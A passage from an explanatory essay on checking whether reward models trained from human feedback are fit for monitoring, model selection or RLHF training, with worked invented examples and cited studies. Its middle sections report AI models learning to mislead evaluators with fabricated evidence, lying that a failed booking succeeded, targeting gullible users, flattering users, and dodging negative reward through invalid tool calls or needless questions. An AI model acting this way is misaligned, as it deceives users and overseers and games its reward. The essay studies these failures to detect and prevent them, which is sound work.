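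Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they trained each new interpreter on the preferences from all the rounds and restarted the policy from the base policy. When they instead continued from the previous policy, the policy did not recover from early over-optimisation, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. They also compared the full distributions of scores and true rewards, because averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring answers. In every round, the distributions moved apart again once the policy was far from the one that had supplied the preferences.

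Methods without a separate reward model also over-optimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve to results from such methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The curve had half the error of a quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

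The limit on useful divergence that Aouad and colleagues derived in 2026 also depends on how widely the comparisons apply. It grows as log(p × M), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit by only about 2.3. A company can use the rule to decide roughly where to start checking, but p is hard to estimate.

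### A procedure for rechecking

The invented company could recheck its interpreter as follows:

1. It sets aside 300 questions and chooses several levels of β at which to test the policy. If its training method has no explicit β, it uses set distances from the base policy instead.
2. At each level, it saves a copy of the policy and samples a new answer to every question. It also takes a separate sample of the highest-scoring answers, where harmful errors are most likely.
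3. Accountants and users judge the answers without seeing the scores or knowing which policy wrote them.
4. The company repeats its earlier validity tests on the new answers, including the rewriting tests and the comparison between languages. It also counts how often each known trait appears, and reviewers look for new ones.
5. It plots the average score and the average judgment against β. For each level, it also plots the individual scores against the judgments.
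6. If the judgments stop rising while the scores continue to rise, it stops training. It collects new preferences between the latest answers, adds them to the old ones, retrains the interpreter and starts again from the base policy.

The table shows an invented result, with scores and judgments on the same ten-point scale.

| β | Average score | Average judgment | Correlation between scores and judgments | Answers with the cheerful line |
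|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.60 | 10% |
| 1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 0.55 | 23% |
| 2 | 6.4 | 5.9 | 0.42 | 45% |
| 3 | 6.9 | 5.8 | 0.25 | 69% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 5.2 | 0.05 | 94% |

If individual judgments have a standard deviation of 2, the difference between two of these averages has a standard error of about 0.16. The company can't tell whether β = 2 or β = 3 is better, but β = 5 is clearly worse than either. It would probably choose 2, since the extra half point of score at β = 3 brought no detectable benefit.

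The falling correlation is weaker evidence. If training makes the answers more alike, their true quality varies less, and the correlation can fall even when the interpreter's errors haven't grown. The gap between the average score and the average judgment, which doesn't have this problem, grows from 0.2 points at β = 1 to 2.4 at β = 5.

A company can roughly estimate the result of training before it begins. Aouad and colleagues sampled 8,192 answers to each test question from the base policy and weighted each answer in proportion to exp(β × score). The weighted average of the true rewards approximates the result of training at that β, and the same answers can be reused for every β. The company could have people judge a sample of answers drawn according to these weights. At high β, though, a few answers carry most of the weight, and an answer that the base policy gives once in 100,000 attempts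 will probably not be among the 8,192.

### When training misleads the judges

Fresh human judgments are not enough if the policy has learned to persuade the judges. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with human evaluators on two tasks. In the first, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for it, and the evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and the evaluators had ten minutes to check it and could run their own tests.

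| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward learned from Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward learned from ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

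Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were barely more correct. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort does not explain the programming result. The programs were harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the reading task, the trained model produced more convincing fabricated evidence and more consistent arguments for wrong answers.

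The models were small, and the evaluators had little time. Still, the result shows a weakness in the rechecking procedure, because the score and the judgment can both rise while quality stays the same. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, training misled people far less often. The invented company therefore needs a criterion that persuasion can't affect. It should run each formula on hidden test spreadsheets, including some with amounts typed as text, and plot the share that pass alongside the judgments.

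### Meta's "Love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports on an interpreter of user reactions to Meta's live chatbot. Users can attach a heart, called a Love reaction, to a message, but only about 0.1% of messages receive one. The researchers trained the interpreter on a million examples, 10% of which had hearts, to estimate the chance that a message would get one. In random pairs of messages from later conversations, one with a heart and one without, it scored the message with the heart higher about 85% of the time.

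Meta's researchers then tested whether the predictor could forecast how users would react to a new policy. For ten versions of the chat model that Meta had not optimised directly for hearts, they calculated the average predicted score on 10,000 fixed prompts. They compared these averages with the changes in the rate of hearts when real users tried each version. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but this is still strong evidence that the predictor could forecast hearts for policies not optimised directly for them.

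Next, Han and colleagues trained policies on the predictor. All three versions in the table had weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Each then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average predicted score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
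| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The trained versions sounded more cheerful, though their answers were about the same length as before. They also asked roughly half as many follow-up questions at the end of a message.

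Some farewells clearly resulted from training the model to earn hearts. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart. By the covariance theorem, training makes such messages more common. In one example, the moderate version answered a greeting with a goodbye. The aggressive version answered gibberish with a goodbye and repeated it turn after turn. Han and colleagues did not see this repetition in the moderate version, although it also used "bye" more often than the baseline.

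The losses are less certain than the gain in hearts. The helpfulness scores come from another reward model, not from people, and the reported declines of 4% and 16% depend on an arbitrary zero point. Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points in the moderate version, which could easily be due to chance if the safety test had 1,000 prompts. Han and colleagues point out that a larger weight on hearts leaves less of the training for the other two goals. Some of the losses may therefore reflect reduced training on those goals, not a direct conflict with hearts.

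### Predicting a reaction and measuring satisfaction

Meta's predictor still forecast hearts reasonably well after training. For the moderate version, its average score rose by 18% and actual hearts rose by 9.7% (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%). For the aggressive version, the score rose by 33% and actual hearts rose by 28% (about 19% to 37%). Both forecasts fall within these intervals, though the intervals are wide. A company that checked only predictive accuracy would have seen little wrong with the aggressive version.

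Han and colleagues' main evidence that hearts measure satisfaction is that users who gave more of them were more likely to return. When the share of messages with hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The analysis controlled for some differences in early use, but enthusiastic people may simply give more hearts and return more often. Even if hearts caused people to return, the 28% increase in hearts was only 0.028 percentage points, which at the same rate would raise the odds of returning by about 0.02%.

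The researchers also found the predictor poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and considered it useful only for improving tone or style. This is direct evidence that it missed part of what users need. They nevertheless call hearts "a solid proxy for user satisfaction". The 0.95 correlation supports a narrower claim, that the predictor could forecast hearts for policies that Meta had not trained to earn them. To test whether the scores tracked satisfaction, Meta would have had to compare them, before and after training, with a measure such as users' considered judgments or success at their tasks.

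### GPT-4o and thumbs-up data

A live trial can miss the same problem if it relies on the signal used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

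The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this reward and several other changes, including better use of memory and fresher data, together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that isolated the effect of the ratings, so the case can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

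The failure of the checks is clearer. OpenAI's tests before release generally looked good, and users in a small live trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and trusted the positive results. Its live trials measure thumbs ratings, direct comparisons between answers and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, all three can improve as the model becomes more sycophantic. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the test results are good.

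In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence from 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, which it examined for signs that Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, values or actions. According to Anthropic, users tended to rate such exchanges favourably at the time, but poorly once they appeared to have acted on the advice. For the invented company, whose target is the user's preference after a month, immediate thanks could therefore be misleading when the advice matters most.

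### Goblins outside the rewarded condition

A reward can also affect answers it was never applied to. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI investigated after users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked to include them. No drop in test results had revealed the change.

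After GPT-5.4 produced even more of them, OpenAI found that the habit was concentrated in an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as the average non-Nerdy response.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared outputs from training that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task rules out differences between tasks, but not other differences between the outputs. For example, playful answers may have scored higher for their jokes and also happened to mention goblins more often. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing only the creature word and scoring the answer again.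 The 76.2% figure also doesn't show how much higher the outputs with creature words scored.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. This may be partly because OpenAI reused model outputs as examples in later training. It found many creature words in the examples for GPT-5.5, which used those words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause.

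The account describes a reward designed to encourage a personality. That reward could have come from a language model following written instructions, and the account does not establish that OpenAI learned it from human signals. The case is therefore evidence about how a rewarded habit spreads in a policy, not about errors in interpreting people. The invented company should still count traits in conversations it doesn't reward. If it reuses the policy's answers as training examples, it should check those too, because they can preserve an interpreter's error after the company replaces the interpreter.

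### Policies that influence feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied how a policy might learn to influence the people who rate it. They repeatedly trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to lie and say the booking had succeeded, or to talk users out of travelling.

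In another task, simulated users described harmful wishes to a chatbot acting as a therapist. When only 2% of users would reward encouragement of these wishes, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and behaved properly with the rest. The descriptions of the 2% implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result did not depend on this particular cue.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and in the 2% experiment they showed none. Filtering out harmful conversations during training helped in some cases. In the booking task, it stopped the lies, but the model learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to detect. All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the rules for how they gave ratings. The study shows that a model can learn to find and exploit users like these if they exist, but not how many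 real users are like them.

This kind of targeting would barely change an average over all users. If answer quality falls by 5 points out of 10 for 2% of users, the overall average falls by only 0.1. A random sample of 50 conversations has a 36% chance of including none of these users. The company should therefore compare the policy's answers to the same question when the user's earlier messages suggest different personalities. It should also sample more conversations from groups whose ratings have risen unusually fast. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious outputs from the conversations used in training, because general tests may never trigger the behaviour.

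A policy can also avoid negative feedback by influencing which of its answers receive feedback. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes an example at Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. It originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as one that reads files. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

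In the second case, part of the reward depended on the code that Composer edited. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because if a reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That condition still needs checking, and here the warning came from a figure that Cursor tracked separately. The invented assistant could also avoid bad ratings by asking another question whenever a formula looks difficult. To catch this, the company would have to track the share of requests that end with a working formula and count unanswered requests as failures.

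## Deciding whether the interpreter is fit for use

No interpreter passes every test, so a company has to decide which faults matter, and that depends on how it plans to use the scores. Kane (2013) builds an approach to educational testing on this idea in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*. In his approach, researchers validate a proposed interpretation or use of the scores rather than the test itself. More ambitious claims need more support, and evidence for an interpretation does not by itself justify a use that relies on it.

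*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) gives the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen, which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer, the results lead to unnecessary biopsies, and treating the cancers it finds often does not improve outcomes. But it is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

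### From a signal to a decision

Kane's approach has two stages. Researchers first write down each inference between the observed behaviour and the decision, along with its assumptions. They then collect evidence and judge whether it supports the whole argument. Cook and Hatala describe four inferences, which apply to the invented assistant as follows:

| Inference | What the company assumes |
|---|---|
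| Scoring | The decoder reads "Great, thanks!" correctly |
| Generalisation | Another reply, retrained copy or wording of the instructions would give a similar score |
| Extrapolation | The score reflects the user's preference after a month |
| Decision | The score is a sound basis for what the company plans to do |

Kane warns that "a chain of reasoning is only as strong as its weakest link", so the company can't average its test results into one overall mark. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) adds that each link must also connect to the next, which is easy to overlook when different people run the studies. For example, if the company measured reliability on volunteers' replies and accuracy on customers' replies, it would not know how reliable the scores of customers' replies are.

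### Three uses of the same scores

The least demanding use is tracking users' average satisfaction with the current assistant from week to week. Random errors largely cancel over thousands of replies, and a constant bias cancels when the company compares one week with another. The company only has to assume that the assistant and how users reply to it stay the same.

Choosing between finished models is harder because a bias no longer cancels if the models differ in the trait that causes it. If one model writes the cheerful line in 10% of its answers and another in 45%, a one-point bonus for the line gives the second model an undeserved average lead of 0.35 points.

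Using the interpreter to train a policy requires the most evidence. The differences in score between competing answers must be right, even for answers the base policy rarely writes, and must stay right as the policy is optimized for high scores. Training also adds a step, because a predictor has to learn from the decoder's scores.

### A validation record

The Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* describes a "validity scorecard", in which test developers summarise their evidence and how far it supports each intended use. The invented company could keep a similar record. Suppose its tests of one interpreter gave all of these invented results:

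| Test | Result | Error revealed | Likely effect on a trained policy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated measurement | Reliability of 0.64 for one score, but 0.40 between answers to the same question | Random error | Quality rises much less than the score | Average many scores; collect more signals before training |
| Two qualities, two signals | Helpfulness score correlates at 0.62 with rated helpfulness and 0.20 with rated agreeableness | No sign of confusion between the two | None expected | Keep the helpfulness score |
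| Deleting the cheerful line | The line adds one point but no usefulness | Shared error | The line rises from 10% to 45% of answers at β = 2 | Correct the reward before training |
| Changing the length | Long answers lead by 0.5 points, but by only 0.2 in people's choices | Shared error | The odds of a long answer rise 1.8 times too much at β = 2 | Accept at β = 2, but not at β = 5 |
| Matched answers in two languages | The score rises half as steeply with quality in Japanese | Error that differs between groups | A useful trait rises from 20% to 40% in English but only 29% in Japanese at β = 2 | Report the languages separately; recalibrate before training |
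| Hidden test spreadsheets | One formula in 1,000 is faulty and scores above the good ones | Rare error among top scores | Best-of-1,000 sampling picks a faulty formula 63% of the time | Run every formula before rewarding it |
| Judgments at several values of β | Judgments peak near β = 2 while scores keep rising | Error that grows with training | Average judgment falls from 5.9 to 5.2 between β = 2 and β = 5 | Do not compare trained versions by score |

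This record justifies monitoring. If individual scores have a variance of 1, the difference between two weekly averages, each based on 1,000 scores, has a standard error of about 0.045 points, so the company would usually detect a drop of 0.15. In Japanese, satisfaction would have to fall twice as far to produce the same drop in score. The company can claim to monitor only immediate satisfaction, because users also thank the assistant for faulty formulas when they haven't noticed the faults.

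The record partly supports using the interpreter to choose between models. It would rank the version trained at β = 5 above the one trained at β = 2, which people prefer. It could still help compare models not trained on its scores, once the company had corrected for the cheerful line. Meta's predictor of Love reactions passed a similar test.

The record does not justify using the interpreter for training. The cheerful line and the faulty formulas are the kinds of error that training amplifies, and fixing them would not show that the interpreter has no others. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool for robotic setup*, a study of surgical training, likewise concludes that its evidence supports using the tool for feedback to trainees but does not yet justify using it for accreditation.

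### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | Error it reduces | Main cost | Error it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better elicitation | Signals that do not reflect the target preference | Users' time | Faults users cannot see, and the interpreter's own mistakes |
| More repeated signals | Random error in people's reactions | Several signals for each answer | Any error that recurs |
| Calibration by group | Unequal intercepts and slopes | Matched answers in every group | Errors common to all groups |
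| Penalty for disagreement | Errors that differ between copies | Several models to train and run | Errors that all copies share |
| Lower β | The growth of every error | Less improvement | The direction of every error |
| Human review | Errors that reviewers recognise | Expert time | Faults that reviewers miss or never see |

Better elicitation means asking people about the preference the company wants to measure. The company could ask a month later whether the accounts balanced, instead of waiting for thanks. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues succeeded in training raters, which is evidence that elicitation can change people's choices, but not that it improves the resulting policy.

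Repeated signals quickly bring diminishing returns. In the invented reliability study, a second reply to each answer would raise the reliability of one copy's score from 0.64 to 0.70, but a hundred replies would raise it only to 0.76, because the errors from retraining and wording would remain. Kishore's simulation showed the same pattern for repeated ratings by one judge.

Calibration by group can correct the intercept, the slope or both. Zhou and colleagues' offsets for each language narrowed the gap in acceptance rates, but an offset does not affect training when all the competing answers are in one language. To affect training in that case, the company would have to correct the Japanese slope, which would also magnify the other errors in the Japanese scores.

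### Penalties for disagreement between copies

A disagreement penalty lowers the reward when retrained copies of the interpreter give an answer different scores:

reward = average score − w × variance of the copies' scores

Suppose four copies score an unusual formula 9, 5, 8 and 4 (invented scores). The average is 6.5 and the variance is 4.25, so subtracting half the variance (w = 0.5) lowers the reward to about 4.4. If all four copies score an ordinary answer 6 and the same answer with the cheerful line 7, the penalty is zero for both, and the cheerful line still adds an undeserved point.

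Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this penalty with five copies that differed only in their training seeds. The copies had 44 million parameters in the main experiments, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. In one condition, the researchers flipped 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among raters. With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, combining the copies improved the final true reward over a single copy by about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, averaging the copies' scores still led to over-optimisation, but the disagreement penalty and taking the lowest of the five scores did not.

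With PPO, the disagreement penalty prevented over-optimisation only when combined with a small penalty, weighted at 0.01, for moving away from the base policy. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced performance. Since the weight is 1/β, these correspond to β = 100 and β = 5 on that reward's scale. The results are encouraging, but Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, so the noise did not favour any kind of answer, whereas real users' shared liking for a cheerful line would favour answers that include one.

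*Helping or Herding?* reports less encouraging results on human preference data. Each of its ensembles had five reward models, and the most effective ensembles used models with different pretraining seeds. When such an ensemble chose summaries by best-of-n, a larger reward model preferred them to the base policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose models shared a pretraining seed and 85.3% for a single model. Pretraining five models from scratch is expensive, and the gain over a single model was less than five percentage points.

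The ensembles also failed to prevent some undesirable behaviors. About 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but roughly 50% of the policy's answers did after the researchers trained it on the ensemble's average score. The same happened with three of the five individual models, so a disagreement penalty might have helped a little. It probably would not have helped when the policy was trained to write factually accurate summaries, because every model in the ensemble led it to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers.

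Combining copies also requires a common zero point. If one copy scores every answer to a question three points lower than the others, its score may always be the lowest, and taking the minimum then discards the other copies' scores. To prevent this, the researchers added a training term that pulled the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, as scores are averaged over more independently trained copies of the interpreter, the policy's true reward approaches the result of training on the copies' expected score. The gap shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of copies. If the expected score is biased, the policy converges on the biased result. Several copies also take more memory and computing, which *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial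 Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid by estimating uncertainty from a single model.

### Lower β and human audits

Lowering β is easy to implement, but it reduces real improvement as well as error. In the invented record, lowering β from 2 to 1 reduces the average judgment from 5.9 to 5.6, and the cheerful line still rises to 23%.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show how little protection a low β guarantees. They study training with a verifier, an automatic check that accepts or rejects each answer. For an idealised training process that starts from the base policy, their bounds combine to give

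change in the share of accepted errors ≤ √(β × (1 − base policy's acceptance rate) / 2)

If the verifier accepts 80% of the base policy's answers, the share of accepted errors can rise or fall by at most 10 percentage points at β = 0.1, but by at most 45 points at β = 2.

They also prove that more data from the verifier cannot fill this gap. Suppose the verifier accepts two kinds of formula and only one kind works. If the other kind worked instead, the verifier would give the same verdicts and training would leave the same records. A correction based only on those records would help in one case and do harm in the other. The company needs outside information about which accepted answers are wrong.

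Moya and colleagues get it from audits:

1. They select accepted answers at random, with known probabilities, and find out whether each is correct.
2. They weight each error they find by one over its chance of selection, so an error found by auditing a quarter of the answers counts four times.
3. They use the weighted errors to estimate which changes to the policy would make errors more common.
4. They push training the other way, after removing any part of the correction that would slow the rise in accepted answers. Whatever probability the correction takes from errors then goes to correct answers.

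The test used a small language model that had to replace a series of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was right about those two and wrong about the rest. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The method worked well with incomplete audits, but the task was artificial and every audit label was right.

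Mistakes by the auditors weaken the correction. If auditors catch a share *a* of the errors and wrongly reject a share *f* of the correct answers, at random within each group, Moya and colleagues' equations imply that the correction keeps a fraction *a* − *f* of its strength. Auditors who catch 80% of the errors and wrongly reject 10% of the correct answers leave the correction with 70% of its strength. The company could compensate with a larger correction, but not if the auditors always miss the same fault, such as formulas that skip amounts typed as text. The auditors would count these formulas as correct, and the correction could make them more common. An answer that the company never selects for audit also has no protection, and very low selection probabilities produce large weights and unstable corrections.

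The same limits apply when the company corrects a score. If the cheerful line gets one undeserved point and the people checking it overrate it by 0.4 points, the corrected reward is still 0.4 points too high. At β = 5, that error would raise the line from 10% of answers to 45%. An audit of 200 comparisons that split about evenly also leaves a 95% margin of error of 0.28 points on the line's value, which at β = 5 could multiply its odds by four. Keeping that factor below two takes about 800 comparisons at β = 5 and 130 at β = 2.

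### Should there be fixed pass marks?

If a company sets a pass mark in advance, it will find it harder to explain away a bad result when it wants to release a model. Kane's approach does not supply a pass mark. *Evaluation of the validity of the physical exercise peer support questionnaire* notes that researchers using Kane's approach must decide without clear guidelines whether evidence is favourable.

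The case against fixed pass marks is that validity is a matter of degree and depends on the use, as Cook and Hatala stress. A reliability of 0.70 may be ample for a weekly average but too low for choosing between two similar answers. Developers may also adjust an interpreter until it just passes, without making it more valid.

A company can avoid much of this by deciding how much harm it will tolerate and calculating the pass mark from that. If it will tolerate an error that at most doubles the odds of an unwanted trait, the largest acceptable error is log(2) / β, or 0.35 points at β = 2 and 0.14 at β = 5. The length error of 0.3 points passes at β = 2 and fails at β = 5, while the cheerful line fails at both. This rule works only for traits the company has thought to test, so the company would still have to repeat its checks during training.

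### Ordering the tests by cost

Full validation takes thousands of human judgments, and a company may object that it can't afford them. Shepard (2016) discusses a similar complaint about educational tests, that the modern definition of validity is too broad to be practical. Shepard answers that Kane's approach sets priorities by identifying the claims that most need investigation.

The company should first run the tests that require no new human judgments. It can delete the cheerful line and rescore the answers, compare retrained copies, and run formulas on hidden spreadsheets. For each remaining test, it can divide the chance that the test will rule out the planned use by the number of judgments the test needs, then run the tests with the highest ratio first. If the results are independent and any failure stops the project, this order requires the fewest judgments on average. The figures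 below are invented, and a real company would have to guess the chances of failure from experience.

| Test | Human judgments | Chance of failure | Chance of failure per 1,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ only in a suspected trait | 130 | 40% | 3.1 |
| Highest-scoring answers | 300 | 45% | 1.5 |
| Repeated replies | 500 | 15% | 0.3 |
| Matched answers in two languages | 1,200 | 30% | 0.25 |

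In this order, the company would need about 810 judgments on average before it found a failure or finished, compared with about 1,770 in the reverse order. A company that intends to repair faults and continue would save fewer judgments, because it would eventually have to run every test.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that a developer can compare reward models on the base policy's answers without training on any of them. The company can likewise compare several candidate interpreters using one set of answers that people have already judged. By weighting those judgments as Aouad and colleagues did, it can predict the result of training on each interpreter. In experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, a similar estimate of the gain in reward typically stabilized with fewer than 1,000 answers per question, though it needed more at high β. They scored those answers with a reward model,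 whereas a company paying people could afford far fewer per question. It could therefore use the method at a low β to reject clearly worse interpreters, then train a trial policy and wait a month for users' verdicts only for the one or two that remain.
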